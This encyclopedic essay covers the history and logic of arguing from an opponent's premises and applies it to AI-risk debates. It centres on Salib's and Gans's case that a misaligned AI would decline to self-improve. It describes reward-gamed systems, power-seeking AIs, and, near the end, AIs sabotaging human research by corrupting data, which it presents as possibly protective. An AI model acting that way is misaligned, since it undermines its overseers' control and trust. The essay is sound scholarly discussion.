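# Arguing from an Opponent's Premises in Debates about AI Risk

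## What does it mean to argue from an opponent's premises?

People who study artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether it poses an existential risk, meaning a danger of human extinction or some comparably permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Much of the dispute is about premises, with one side asserting that advanced AI systems will probably have some property and the other side denying it. Some critics instead grant one of the other side's beliefs and argue that it counts against another.

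The law professor Peter Salib gives an example. Many people who fear AI hold that alignment, getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend, is a very hard, unsolved problem. Many of them also expect a capable AI to improve itself repeatedly until people cannot control the result. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2024) grants that alignment has no reliable solution, but argues that an AI able to build its own successor would face the same problem as its human makers. Without a way to align the successor, it would risk creating a powerful competitor with different goals. Salib concludes that explosive self-improvement is less likely than the usual accounts assume. In an earlier version, Salib (2023) wrote that an improved AI threatens its unimproved original just as a smarter-than-human AI threatens humans.

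An argument from an opponent's premises, or internal critique, uses premises that the other side holds to reach a conclusion that the other side rejects. The target is the person or position whose premises the arguer uses. The arguer need not share those premises. Salib asserts that no reliable method of alignment exists, so the argument is also an ordinary one, from one of Salib's beliefs to another. An engineer who thought alignment easy could make the same argument to the same target, but it would not give the engineer a reason to accept its conclusion.

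The conflict can be probabilistic rather than a strict contradiction. Someone can consistently believe that alignment is hard and that AIs will improve themselves anyway, but Salib claims that believing the first should lower one's confidence in the second. Most internal critiques about AI risk are of this kind.

### From Aristotle to Locke

In the *Rhetoric*, Aristotle advised speakers to search an opponent's case for contradictions of dates, acts or words. In one example, the speaker mocks a man whose words contradict his deeds, because he professes devotion to his fellow citizens but conspired with the Thirty, the oligarchs who ruled Athens in 404–403 BC. Aristotle's works on logic describe something closer to internal critique. A questioner asks someone defending a thesis a series of questions, then uses the answers as premises to deduce that the thesis is false. According to the Stanford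 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on fallacies, Aristotle regarded the result as a refutation relative to the answerer.

The Latin name of the method, *argumentum ad hominem*, or "argument to the person", comes from the same tradition. Hitchcock's *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy* traces it to a passage in Aristotle's *Metaphysics* that discusses the principle that a statement and its denial cannot both be true, and distinguishes absolute proof from proof relative to a particular person. Thomas Aquinas, commenting on the passage in the thirteenth century, called the relative kind *demonstratio ad hominem*. By the seventeenth century, logic textbooks used the phrase for arguing about any subject from what the other party had conceded. The other party then had to accept the conclusion, take back a concession or challenge the inference.

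Galileo's *Letter to Benedetto Castelli*, written to a friend in December 1613, gives a full example. The Dowager Grand Duchess of Tuscany had cited the Book of Joshua, in which God stops the sun to lengthen the day, as evidence that the sun moves and the earth does not. Galileo wrote that biblical passages should come last in disputes about nature. But he then conceded the literal reading, on condition that the opponent stick to it too, and asked what it implied for the opponent's own astronomy.

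In the earth-centred system of Ptolemy and Aristotle, the sun has two motions. Its own motion carries it from west to east, once round the sky in a year. The outermost sphere, the Prime Mobile, causes night and day by carrying the sun and everything else round the earth from east to west every twenty-four hours. The sun's own motion runs against this daily motion and slightly delays each sunset, so if God had stopped the sun's own motion, the day would have been shorter. To lengthen the day, God would have had to stop the Prime Mobile, but in the text it is the sun that stops. The opponent therefore could not accept both Ptolemy's system and a literal reading of Joshua.

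Galileo went further and claimed that the passage agrees very well with Copernicus. For this he needed premises of his own. He had observed that the sun rotates, and he thought its rotation probably drives the planets, so that stopping the sun would stop the whole system, including the turning earth. *(Copernican) Experiences and the (Copernican) Bible in Galileo's Letter to Castelli*, by Vesel, quotes the historian Ernan McMullin, who called the argument an ingenious *ad hominem* that had puzzled commentators who failed to see that it was one. McMullin found the addition about the sun's rotation "a little too clever". Vesel agrees that the argument is *ad hominem* but thinks McMullin undersells Galileo's strategy. Only the half against Ptolemy rests on the opponent's beliefs. The half in favour of Copernicus depends on Galileo's physics, which was wrong about the sun's rotation driving the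 planets.

In *The Concept of Ad Hominem Argument in Galileo and Locke*, an essay first published in 1974, Finocchiaro (2005) reports that Galileo used this technique very frequently and sometimes discussed it openly.

The definition that later writers quote comes from John Locke's *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689). Locke described pressing an opponent with "consequences drawn from his own principles or concessions", and said the practice was already called *argumentum ad hominem*. He ranked it below proofs drawn from the foundations of knowledge or probability, because showing that someone else is wrong does not prove that you are right. ICAR's *Ad hominem*, a dictionary entry from a French research laboratory, pairs Locke's account with a more favorable comment from Leibniz, who observed that such an argument at least shows that one or other of the opponent's assertions is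 false.

In practice, Locke was also more accepting of such arguments than his theory suggests. *John Locke's Practice of Argumentation* (Longaker, 2014) examines three public disputes in which clergymen attacked his writings on knowledge, religion and toleration. Locke argued from his opponents' premises, and when they argued from his, he accepted the move as fair but disputed the conclusion. He reacted much less favourably when John Edwards, after drawing heretical conclusions from Locke's book on Christianity, grouped him with heretical sects.

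### How the phrase came to mean an insult

Today most people use *ad hominem* to mean an attack on someone's character. Hitchcock finds no trace of that meaning in the tradition from Aristotle to Locke, and dates the change to the nineteenth century. In *Elements of Logic* (1826), Richard Whately still treated the older kind, which argues from an opponent's own premises, as legitimate. But he warned that it becomes a fallacy when a conclusion that binds only the opponent is presented as binding everyone. He also recorded a "lax and popular" usage that included appeals to the opponent's character and past conduct. His example was a sportsman, accused of cruelty for killing hares, who asks his accusers why they eat meat.

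In 1847, Augustus De Morgan put appeals to concessions and attacks on persons under one heading and complained that they generally answer the wrong point. W. S. Jevons later simplified this complaint into a textbook definition, in which an *argumentum ad hominem* rests on the character or position of the people involved rather than the merits of the case. He illustrated it with a solicitor's advice to a barrister: "No case; abuse the plaintiff's attorney". Later textbooks followed Jevons. Specialists who want the older sense of the term now often write *ex concessis*, "from what the other has conceded".

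### Insults, reductios and arguments that prove too much

A critic who says that the head of an AI company talks about extinction to impress investors is making a claim about motive. That claim may be a good reason to check the executive's statements carefully, as Hitchcock allows for allegations of bias in general, but the statements could still be true. An internal critique relies only on the target's beliefs, so it applies equally to anyone else who holds them, whatever their character or interests. Complaints that people do not act on their professed beliefs fall somewhere between the two, since conduct is indirect evidence of what a person believes.

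A *reductio ad absurdum* on shared premises is more powerful than an internal critique. The classic example is Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. If there were finitely many, multiplying them all together and adding one would give a number with a prime factor not on the list. Everyone accepts the rest of the proof, so everyone has to reject the assumption that the primes are finite. In an internal critique, the supporting premises are also the target's, so people who don't share them can reject the conclusion. Galileo's argument, for example, gave an astronomer who read Joshua figuratively no reason to give up Ptolemy's system.

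A critic who says that an argument proves too much is objecting to its pattern of reasoning. For example, one case for optimism about AI is that causing a catastrophe would be bad for business, so even companies that care only about profit will invest in safety. The philosophers Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini report this argument in their survey *Artificial Intelligence* and call it reasonable in principle. A critic might reply that by the same reasoning banks would never take risks that ruin them, and in 2008 several did. This reply relies on a fact that anyone can look up, not on a belief peculiar to optimists. The optimist would then have to explain why AI companies would be more careful than banks.

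One risk of internal critique is that the opponent may never have held the premise. In their 1662 logic textbook, Antoine Arnauld and Pierre Nicole listed among the common sophisms attributing to opponents consequences that they disavow. This mistake is easy to make in debates about AI, where people often reach the same alarming conclusion for different reasons.

### The standard case for AI risk

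Most of those routes rely on some of the same five premises. Authors word the premises differently, and the explanations here follow Bales and colleagues.

1. **Superintelligence is feasible.** People can build AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The philosopher David Chalmers argues that if evolution could produce human-level intelligence, nothing in principle stops engineers from producing it too, and a method that gets that far may well go further.

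2. **The orthogonality thesis.** Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Nick Bostrom, who defended the thesis in 2012, means by intelligence skill at finding effective means to an end, whatever the end may be.

3. **Instrumental convergence.** Very different goals make the same means useful, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. An AI whose only goal was to prove mathematical theorems could still use money, to hire research assistants or pay for computers.

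4. **Alignment is hard.** Developers train many systems by rewarding good performance, and the reward can miss what they wanted. One system, which its developers rewarded for points in a boat-racing game, steered in circles collecting points instead of winning the race. Even a well-chosen reward can leave a system with a goal that fits only the training environment. Another system learned to gather shields in a virtual world with monsters, and went on gathering them where there were no monsters.

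5. **Self-improvement is likely.** Once AI can contribute to AI research, it will help to make more capable AI, which will be better still at the research. The driver could be an AI that improves itself for its own ends, or human developers who want a better product.

The pessimist concludes from these premises that some AI system will probably pursue goals its makers did not intend, gain more power than people can take back, and cause a catastrophe.

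The fifth premise has a quantitative form in Chalmers's version, which relies on a proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If *I* is the amount of intelligence available at a given time and *C* is the capacity for design, then *C* = *aI* for some positive constant *a*. Bales and colleagues point out that the equation makes sense only if one can multiply amounts of intelligence. If one can only rank systems from less to more intelligent, "proportionate" has no meaning. They also ask why anyone should expect proportionate rather than diminishing returns, though they add that Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only for enough steps to reach superintelligence.

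The list assumes that advanced AI systems will have goals and that people will deploy dangerous systems, either because they are rushing to compete or because a system behaves well during development and badly afterwards. The case can also be made without rapid self-improvement. Bales and colleagues note that large numbers of easily copied AIs might gain power by cooperating, or that people might hand power to them, as an army might by giving AI control of its drones. They advise readers to treat the arguments as aiming for plausibility rather than proof.

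### Pessimists and optimists

A pessimist in this debate thinks an AI catastrophe is likely on the present course. The best-known recent statement of this view is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They hold that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone on earth. On the book's website, under the heading *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, they argue that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, since being smarter helps with almost any aim, but that they won't necessarily change in ways people would like.

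Many people worry without going that far. In 2022 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at more than 10 percent. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for their work on the methods behind modern AI, signed a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Salib recounts that the chief executives of all three major AI laboratories signed it too.

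Optimists think an AI catastrophe is unlikely or manageable, but they disagree about where the standard argument for AI risk fails. The psychologist Steven Pinker holds that because people create AI systems, they can design them not to cause large-scale harm. The engineer Eric Drexler argues that building highly capable AI without dangerous goals is both possible and desirable. The philosopher David Thorstad expects the growth of AI capabilities to level off, and finds too little support for the proportionality thesis. A critic who wants to argue from an optimist's premises therefore needs to choose a particular optimist. Someone can doubt runaway growth, as Thorstad does, without sharing Pinker's confidence in designers.

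## What can such an argument prove?

Suppose a critic correctly reports an opponent's premises and draws from them a conclusion that the opponent rejects. If the reasoning is valid, meaning that the premises cannot all be true while the conclusion is false, the critic has proved that at least one of the opponent's beliefs is false, but not which one.

Someone might believe that every AI company in a race cuts corners on safety, that a certain company is in a race, and that this company does not cut corners. Any two of these beliefs can be true together, but they imply that the third is false, so a critic can argue against any one of the three. One critic might accept the first two beliefs and conclude that the company cuts corners. Another might accept that the company is careful and in a race, and conclude that racing is less harmful than people think. Both critics start from the same conflict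 but choose different beliefs to reject.

### The five replies

When Whately's sportsman asks his accusers why they eat meat, he is arguing that anyone who eats meat must see nothing wrong with killing harmless animals for pleasure, and so should see nothing wrong with the hunt. An accuser has five possible replies.

1. **Give up the conclusion.** The accuser decides that shooting a hare is no worse than eating lamb, and withdraws the accusation.

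2. **Give up a premise.** The accuser decides that killing animals for pleasure is always wrong and stops eating meat. The accusation stands.

3. **Deny ever holding the premise.** The accuser eats meat but has always thought it wrong, much as many smokers think smoking unwise.

4. **Deny that the result follows.** The accuser thinks it acceptable to kill animals for food, and points out that this implies nothing about killing them for sport. De Morgan took roughly this line, arguing that the two cases are not really parallel.

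5. **Add a premise that removes the conflict.** The accuser admits that eating meat looks inconsistent with the accusation, but adds that people need to eat and nobody needs to hunt for fun.

Denying that the result follows is easily confused with adding a premise. Someone who denies that the result follows is saying that the critic's argument was never any good, while someone who adds a premise concedes that it had some force until the new information came in. A new premise can remove that force only if the argument was less than a strict proof, because no extra premise can undo a valid deduction. If all humans are mortal and Socrates is human, then Socrates is mortal, whatever else we learn about him.

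The sportsman's argument is weaker than a deduction. Hitchcock, in *Is there an argumentum ad hominem fallacy?*, reads it as shifting the burden of proof to the meat-eaters, who now have to find a relevant difference between killing for food and killing for sport. Most internal critiques about AI risk are also probabilistic, so their targets can nearly always look for a premise to add. That reply is only as good as the reasons for the new premise, and the critic has little reason to accept a premise whose only support is that it rescues the target's view.

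### Whom the result binds

Whately's warning about whom the conclusion binds applies to all such arguments. In the words Finocchiaro quotes in *Valid Ad Hominem Arguments in Philosophy*, they show only that "this man is bound to admit it", given his principles or conduct. The sportsman has not shown that hunting is harmless, and a vegetarian who overhears the exchange can still condemn both parties.

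A successful critique of pessimism is not by itself evidence for optimism. Suppose a critic shows that a pessimist's beliefs about alignment conflict with their beliefs about self-improvement. Readers who never held those beliefs learn that the pessimist is inconsistent, but they learn nothing about AI. The pessimist may not become less worried either. For example, someone who expects AI systems to give clear warning signs and governments to do nothing might decide that these beliefs conflict. If they then stop expecting warning signs, they will be more worried than before.

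A critique can still matter indirectly. Many people think AI is dangerous partly because experts they trust say so, and they have some reason to trust those experts less if the experts' case turns out to be incoherent. But discrediting the experts does not show that AI is safe. Anyone who wants to show that needs premises about AI that are true, or at least that the audience accepts. The same is true when a pessimist catches an optimist in a contradiction.

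### Must philosophical criticism work this way?

The American philosopher Henry W. Johnstone Jr. thought that philosophers could prove something only by criticizing a position in terms of its own presuppositions. This is the old sense of *ad hominem*, and he held that all valid philosophical arguments are *ad hominem* in that sense. By "valid" he meant that an argument establishes what it claims to establish, which is a stronger requirement than validity in logic.

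Finocchiaro explains the idea with one of Johnstone's examples. The philosopher Norman Malcolm had written that ordinary language is the only correct language. Objecting that Plato, Kant and Sartre used words in extraordinary ways would assume what is in dispute, because Malcolm would say that they were using language incorrectly. A better objection starts from Malcolm's own usage: he counted the technical talk of physicists as "ordinary language", which is not what people ordinarily mean by the phrase. By his own standard, then, his thesis is incorrectly stated. Malcolm could rescue it by making an exception for statements about ordinary language, but he would then have abandoned his original thesis.

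Johnstone also relied on Berkeley's case against the materialists, who argued that material bodies probably exist because they would explain our sensations. Berkeley replied that the materialists admitted they could not understand how matter acts on mind. Their admission shows that they had no explanation to offer, but it leaves open whether one exists.

In a 1968 doctoral dissertation, Warren Hockenos objected that if a critic establishes that a position is inconsistent, the inconsistency is an objective fact about that position, so the argument is no longer merely relative to a person. Johnstone said that objections of this kind had led him to modify his view over the years. The objection also helps clarify what an internal critique achieves. Such a critique can establish that certain beliefs conflict, which anyone can check, whatever they think about AI. But only people who accept the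 other beliefs have to conclude that a particular one is false.

Finocchiaro's main objection is that philosophers also construct arguments for views of their own, such as Plato's argument that the soul is immortal because it is simple. Johnstone answered that even these are disguised criticisms. He read John Stuart Mill's "proof" that happiness is desirable, for example, as an attack on Kant. But Kant would reject Mill's premises as Johnstone reconstructs them, so the proof can't be an argument from Kant's presuppositions. Finocchiaro concludes that Johnstone was probably right about philosophical criticism and wrong about philosophical argument in general.

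Even the narrower claim covers only part of the dispute about AI. Johnstone contrasted philosophy with natural science, where he thought truth and falsity do not depend on anyone's arguments. Whether an AI system deceives its testers is a scientific question, and an experimenter can surprise a pessimist or an optimist with a result that neither had conceded in advance. Whether a very intelligent being could have a worthless goal is closer to the philosophical questions Johnstone had in mind.

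### When the premises are only probable

Few people in this debate are certain of their premises. Most instead have credences, which are degrees of belief expressed as probabilities between 0 and 1. This uncertainty changes what an internal critique can prove, and an exact rule gives the size of the change.

In *The Logic of Uncertainty*, Edgington (1995) introduces the rule with a story about a student, John. A notice says that either Dullard or Bright will give the logic lecture. John meets Bright hurrying away, infers that Dullard will be lecturing, and goes to the pub. A friend there objects that John's conclusion is less certain than either of his premises, because the notice might be wrong or Bright might have been lying. She is right, but there is a limit to how much less certain it can be.

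Define the uncertainty of a claim as 1 minus its probability, which is the probability that it is false. In a valid argument, the uncertainty of the conclusion is at most the sum of the uncertainties of the premises. In symbols, if premises *P*₁ to *P*ₙ together entail a conclusion *Q*, then

*u*(*Q*) ≤ *u*(*P*₁) + … + *u*(*P*ₙ).

The rule holds because the argument is valid, so *Q* can be false only if at least one premise is false. The probability that *Q* is false is therefore no greater than the probability that at least one premise is false. That probability is no greater than the sum of the premises' separate probabilities of being false, since the sum counts twice any case in which two premises are both false. Edgington credits the philosopher Ernest Adams with seeing why the rule matters. If John is 99 percent sure of each of his two premises, he should be at least 98 percent sure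 that Dullard is lecturing.

An internal critic can use the rule to work out how much pressure an argument can exert. Suppose a pessimist believes some claim *C* and also holds three premises that together entail that *C* is false. The uncertainty of that conclusion is the probability of *C*, so the pessimist's credence in *C* cannot coherently exceed the sum of the three premises' uncertainties. If the pessimist gives each premise 0.9, the cap is 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.3, and any higher credence in *C* is incoherent. If the pessimist gives each premise 0.8, the cap is 0.6. Someone who gives each premise 0.8 and *C* 0.6 is therefore coherent, even though they consider each of the four claims more likely than not and the four cannot all be true.

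Such a person might think there is a 40 percent chance that all three premises are true and *C* is false. For each premise, they might also see a 20 percent chance that it alone is false and *C* is true. Each premise then has a probability of 0.8, and *C* has a probability of 0.6. These numbers require that no two premises are false together. If the pessimist instead regards the premises as independent, multiplying their probabilities lowers the cap on *C* from 0.6 to about 0.49.

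Every premise that a critic adds raises the cap. The table gives the highest coherent credence in *C* for arguments of different lengths.

| Credence in each premise | 3 premises | 5 premises | 10 premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6 | no limit | no limit |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 | no limit |
| 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.1 |

If someone is 90 percent sure of each step in a ten-step critique, the critique puts no limit on how confident they may be in *C*. In 1975, Adams and Levine connected the rule with the lottery paradox. In a lottery with a million tickets, you can be almost certain that any given ticket will lose, yet it does not follow that you should expect them all to lose. The paradox depends on the large number of premises.

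Critiques often depend on more premises than they state, because the rule applies only to valid arguments and a critic may have left out the premises that would make the argument valid. Edgington gives two examples. If you are 90 percent sure that Mary will outscore John in a test, and 80 percent sure that John will outscore Sue, you have to be at least 70 percent sure that Mary will outscore Sue. But in tennis, you can be 90 percent sure that Mary will beat John and 80 percent sure that John will beat Sue, and still hold any opinion about Mary's chances against Sue, because Sue could beat Mary even if Mary beat John and John beat Sue.

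Critics who argue from an opponent's premises about AI usually have to add premises of their own. To get from "alignment is hard" to "an AI will not build its own successor", a critic also needs premises about what the AI would know and how it would act on that knowledge. These added premises are uncertain, and the opponent may never have held them.

The force of a critique also depends on how confident the target was in *C*. A cap of 0.3 is a serious problem for someone who thinks catastrophe nearly certain, but not for someone like Carlsmith, whose worry doesn't depend on catastrophe being likely. Hardly anyone has credences this exact, so a target who gives *C* 0.35 when the cap is 0.3 has not said anything absurd. Edgington treats the numbers as an idealization and warns against relying on results that depend on small differences between them.

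### Which belief to give up

A target who admits that some of their beliefs conflict usually has to give up at least one. In 1985, Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the best-known formal theory of how to choose. Its guiding idea is that people should give up no more than they have to. In the example of the racing AI companies, though, giving up any one of the three beliefs would resolve the conflict, so the theory needs a way to rank them. Gärdenfors called this ranking *entrenchment*. One belief is more entrenched than another if the person would keep it when forced to choose between them.

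One rule for the ranking is that a belief must be at least as entrenched as any belief that entails it, because nobody can consistently drop the first and keep the second. For example, someone who expects superintelligence by 2035 can give up that date and still believe that superintelligence is feasible, but can't consistently decide that it is infeasible and still expect it by 2035.

Entrenchment is different from confidence. A physicist may be as sure of what she had for breakfast as she is that energy is conserved. If the two conflicted, she would doubt her memory of breakfast, because so much of physics relies on the conservation of energy. Something similar may happen in debates about AI. If a critic finds a conflict among the beliefs of a pessimist who has built years of work on the difficulty of alignment, the pessimist will probably doubt one of her other beliefs first.

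That can be reasonable or stubborn, and the formal theory doesn't distinguish the two because it takes each person's ranking as given. Two pessimists with the same beliefs could respond to the same critique by revising their views in opposite ways, and the theory would allow both. A critic who wants a target to give up a particular belief therefore has to argue that this belief has the weakest support, which usually requires evidence from outside the target's view.

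It may also be reasonable to give up none of the conflicting beliefs. In 1965 Makinson described an author who believes every statement in a new book but admits in the preface that it must contain some mistakes. These beliefs cannot all be true, but the author has checked each statement carefully, and experience with other books supports the admission in the preface. It would be odd to demand that the author withdraw a statement at random.

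By the rule about uncertainties, an author who is 99 percent sure of each of a hundred statements can coherently be certain that the book contains a mistake, because the uncertainties add up to 1. A pessimist or an optimist with many views about AI might likewise respond to a critic who finds a conflict among those views by saying that they are confident in each one but accept that at least one is wrong.

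But this defence weakens quickly as the number of conflicting beliefs falls. If several beliefs cannot all be true, at least one must be false, so by the same rule their uncertainties must add up to at least 1. A hundred conflicting beliefs can each have a credence of 0.99. With three, at least one must have a credence of two thirds or lower, and with two, the credences cannot add up to more than 1. A target who is 90 percent sure of each of three claims, and learns that they conflict, can't use this defence. So the hardest critiques to ignore are those that use only a few beliefs, all firmly held by the target.

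### Arguing honestly from premises you reject

A person who argues from premises they think are false is somewhat suspicious. Political philosophers have discussed this problem at length because religious and secular citizens often try to persuade each other this way.

Rawls (1997), in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, called this practice *reasoning from conjecture*. You start from what you believe or guess other people's basic doctrines are, and try to show them that they can support a fair democratic constitution even if they thought they couldn't. For example, a secular person might suggest to religious citizens that they could regard tolerance of other faiths as a limit God sets on human liberty. Rawls insisted that conjecture be "sincere and not manipulative". Those who use it must explain their intentions openly and say that they do not assert the premises.

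Rawls wanted to show people that their beliefs were compatible with a conclusion they had resisted, whereas most internal critics try to show that someone's beliefs are incompatible. His requirement applies to both, so an optimist who argues from the premise that alignment is difficult should say whether they believe it.

Micah Schwartzman, a law professor at the University of Virginia, developed Rawls's idea and defended it against the objections that reasoning from conjecture is insincere, that it is a kind of cultural imperialism, and that outsiders lack the authority to interpret a doctrine they do not share. Baldwin Wong has since responded to the charge of insincerity by proposing that speakers should disclose their own beliefs and their reasons for arguing as they do, and should be willing to change their minds, even about their most basic political views. Wong's example is a speech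 Bernie Sanders gave in 2015 at Liberty University, an evangelical Christian institution. Sanders presented himself as a secular Jew and quoted the New Testament to argue that Christians should regard income inequality as a great moral issue.

Stevens and Clayton, in *Further Thoughts on Talking to the Unreasonable*, accept Wong's account of what sincerity requires but doubt that meeting those requirements will help much, because a sincere speaker can still seem insincere. Believers may suspect an outsider of bias, or find it arrogant to be told what their own faith implies. Saying openly that you think their premises are false may make matters worse. Schwartzman suggests that outsiders can gain some credibility by showing that they have studied the doctrine, but Stevens and Clayton reply that such study takes a lot of effort and that some believers will remain unmoved. They think these arguments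 are usually better left to people who share the faith, though they say that which approach works best is an empirical question.

Pessimists about AI might listen more readily to another pessimist who points out a conflict in their views than to an AI company executive who points out the same conflict, even though it would be equally real in both cases.

### Improving a view or restating it

A critic also has to decide which version of the target's view to use. One option is *steelmanning*, which means addressing the strongest version of an argument that the critic can construct, even if nobody has put it forward. The other is to restate the view as its holders would. Someone who can do this well passes what the economist Bryan Caplan calls an *ideological Turing test*, after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a human.

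Rob Bensinger, in *ITT-passing and civility are good; “charity” is bad; steelmanning is niche* (2022), recommends restating an opponent's view accurately. He thinks steelmanning has its uses but makes other people's real beliefs, and their mistakes, harder to see. The post quotes two people who have long been criticized about AI and philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky dislikes it when critics engage with steelmanned versions of his arguments, because they "rarely resemble my actual views". Yudkowsky writes that steelmanning is not a tool for understanding or communication.

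Zack M. Davis, in *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche* (2024), argues the opposite. Davis is more interested in the world than in other people's beliefs about it, and does not want critics to have to master his views before they point out a flaw. He compares good argument to programming, where one person suggests a change to the code and another accepts an improved version. If a criticism is faulty but could be repaired to expose a real weakness, he wants to hear the repaired version. Several commenters replied that you cannot improve an argument you have misunderstood, and that people often misunderstand without noticing. Davis grants that some people who think they are steelmanning make arguments worse, and thinks the right remedy is to ask them to restate the view first.

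Davis has a good case when two people are trying to work out what is true about AI. In an internal critique, though, the premises are the target's actual beliefs. If a critic replaces one of them with a better one, the target can truthfully say that they never held it, and the argument fails. So the critic needs to restate the premises first, ideally so well that the target would thank them. The Marginalian's *How to Criticize with Kindness* lists this as the first of four rules for critics that the philosopher Daniel Dennett adapted from the game theorist Anatol Rapoport. Steelmanning becomes useful once the critic has found a conflict, because the critic can then look for the best premise that the target might add to remove it, and address that premise before the target raises it.

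An opponent's reasons for a premise can matter as much as the premise. Yudkowsky suggests telling an opponent when you reject their argument for a claim but accept the claim on other grounds, and being ready to hear that their later conclusions depend on the original argument. For instance, two pessimists may both say that alignment is hard, one because nobody understands how to give a mind a goal and the other because companies are too rushed to do it properly. A critic who argues that an AI would have the same trouble with its own successor has a case against the first pessimist, but the second can answer that an AI might take its time.

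## If alignment is hard, would an AI avoid improving itself?

Salib argued that an AI would be wary of a successor that might not share its goals. An economist had made a similar case in 2017, and several forum users have made it too. The shortest version, a two-paragraph forum post called *If Alignment is Hard, then so is Self-Improvement*, concludes that a misaligned AI could improve itself rapidly only if it could also solve alignment.

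Pessimists can hardly dismiss the worry about changing goals, because it comes from their own writings. Bostrom lists keeping one's present goals among the means that are useful for almost any end, since an AI whose goals change will stop pursuing the ones it has now. Yudkowsky and Soares have also worked on the problem. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites a 2013 paper that Yudkowsky co-wrote and a 2015 paper that Soares co-wrote, both on how an agent could justify trusting a successor it cannot fully simulate.

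### A paperclip maker that refuses power

Gans (2017) turned the argument into an economic model in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, which *AI & Society* published in 2026. The model starts from Bostrom's story of an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which converts the whole earth into paperclip factories.

In the model, each person has a strength *s* between 0 and 1, and anyone can take everything that a weaker person owns. A person of strength *s* owns resources *f*(*s*). The AI starts with no strength but can buy more, and reaching strength *y* costs *c*(*y*). It can then take the property of everyone weaker, which leaves it with

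∫₀^*y* *f*(*s*) d*s* − *c*(*y*)

to spend on paperclips. If a little more strength always brings in more than it costs, so that *f*(*s*) is greater than *c*′(*s*) at every level, the AI keeps going until it is stronger than everyone and owns everything. Gans accepts this part of the pessimist's story, then asks how the AI would get its strength.

Gans assumes that an AI can improve itself only by using other AIs with specific goals of their own, and that gaining power takes an AI that specializes in it. So to gain power, the paperclip AI would have to switch on a specialist whose only goal is power. The specialist would soon be the stronger of the two and would take the paperclip AI's resources. The paperclip AI can expect to get paperclips only if it leaves the specialist off, so it does. It will still build AIs that do research, because those don't gather power. It has to get its resources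 by trade, and people end up no worse off than before.

Gans argues that even if the paperclip AI programmed the specialist to hand over the power it gathered, the specialist would keep gathering more because it could never be certain that its job was finished. Bostrom reasons the same way about an AI that has made a million paperclips and keeps recounting them.

Salib praises Gans's paper but finds two of its assumptions too strong. The first, which combines the two above, is that an AI can improve itself only by creating narrower AIs that specialize in power. The second is that the AI cannot solve alignment. Gans concedes that a great deal depends on the first. If an AI can learn and change while binding itself to its original goals, the catastrophe is again a danger, and Gans leaves open whether an AI could do that. Under the second assumption, the model treats the specialist's betrayal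 as certain. If the specialist had even a small chance of staying loyal, the paperclip AI would have to weigh the gamble of creating it against the certain outcome of not doing so, and it might take the gamble.

### Why the premises might apply to AIs too

Salib tries to reach a similar conclusion without those assumptions. The orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence do not depend on who builds the dangerous system. If a paperclip AI builds a stronger AI to collect steel, the steel AI may start by dismantling the paperclip AI's hardware. When Salib writes that an AI "fears" something, the word is shorthand for how a system that pursues goals would act.

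Alignment may not be as hard for an AI as it is for people. Developers train an AI with an objective function, which is code that scores its performance. The AI could copy that code into its successor, whereas nobody can copy human values that way. Salib argues that this advantage is not real, and considers two ways the AI could use the code.

In the first case, each AI has its own copy of the function. If the function rewards an AI only for the paperclips it makes itself, the successor does better by taking the original's metal, so even an exact duplicate could be a rival. Salib expects most AIs to have self-centred goals like this, because a training signal that rewarded an AI whenever anyone made a paperclip would teach it very little.

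In the second, the same function scores both AIs, so whatever raises one's score raises the other's. But the AIs may not care about the score. Training can leave a system with a goal that was only correlated with reward, like the system that kept gathering shields where there were no monsters. Salib imagines a paperclip AI that values bending metal, and a successor that discovers casting and comes to value that instead. The successor scores better, but from the original's point of view it is wasting metal. To pass on its goal of bending metal, the original would have to find that goal among billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. People can't do that with AIs either, which is one of the main reasons alignment is hard for them.

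### Which ability comes first

An AI that can improve itself might not notice the danger in doing so, or might know how to avoid it. Salib therefore considers three abilities an AI could gain: improving itself, seeing the risk, and aligning the improved AI. Its behavior depends on the order in which it gains them.

| Order of appearance | What the AI does | Danger to people, in Salib's view |
|---|---|---|
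| Improve, see, align | Improves at first, then stops until it can align successors | Moderate |
| Improve, align, see | Improves without stopping | High |
| See, improve, align | Holds back until it can align successors | Low |
| See, align, improve | Holds back until it can do both | Low |
| Align, see, improve | Improves as soon as it can | High |
| Align, improve, see | Improves as soon as it can | High |

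Salib thinks "see, improve, align" is by far the most likely order. An AI needs to understand that it has goals, and that a better system might have different ones, before it can deliberately do either of the other two. Since there seem to be many more ways to build a capable AI than a capable and aligned one, research on alignment will probably turn up unsafe improvements first. People show the same pattern, in that most can follow the argument for AI risk, few can advance the state of the art, and nobody has solved alignment.

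Salib therefore predicts that AI progress will level off at roughly human ability, "at least if the AIs have any say". People and AIs would then work on alignment from similar positions, and people might solve it first.

Salib also has a fallback argument. If AIs usually learned to align their successors before they learned to improve themselves, alignment would have to be easier than improving AI. People can already improve AI, so they would probably solve alignment soon too. But this assumes that alignment is equally hard for people and AIs. If an AI can align a successor more easily than people can align the AI, the dangerous orders could be likely even if people aren't close to solving alignment.

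### Could AIs hold back together?

An AI that would rather not improve itself might do so anyway if it expected other AIs to, but Salib thinks AIs could coordinate better than people. They might show each other their code, or predict each other's choices because they are copies, and coordination would be easier at first because there would be few of them. They might also sabotage human research, by corrupting data or adding bugs, to stop people from building a superintelligence. Salib suggests that AIs could thereby protect people from a danger of their own making. A pessimist would probably reply that AIs able to sabotage their makers' research are already out of control.

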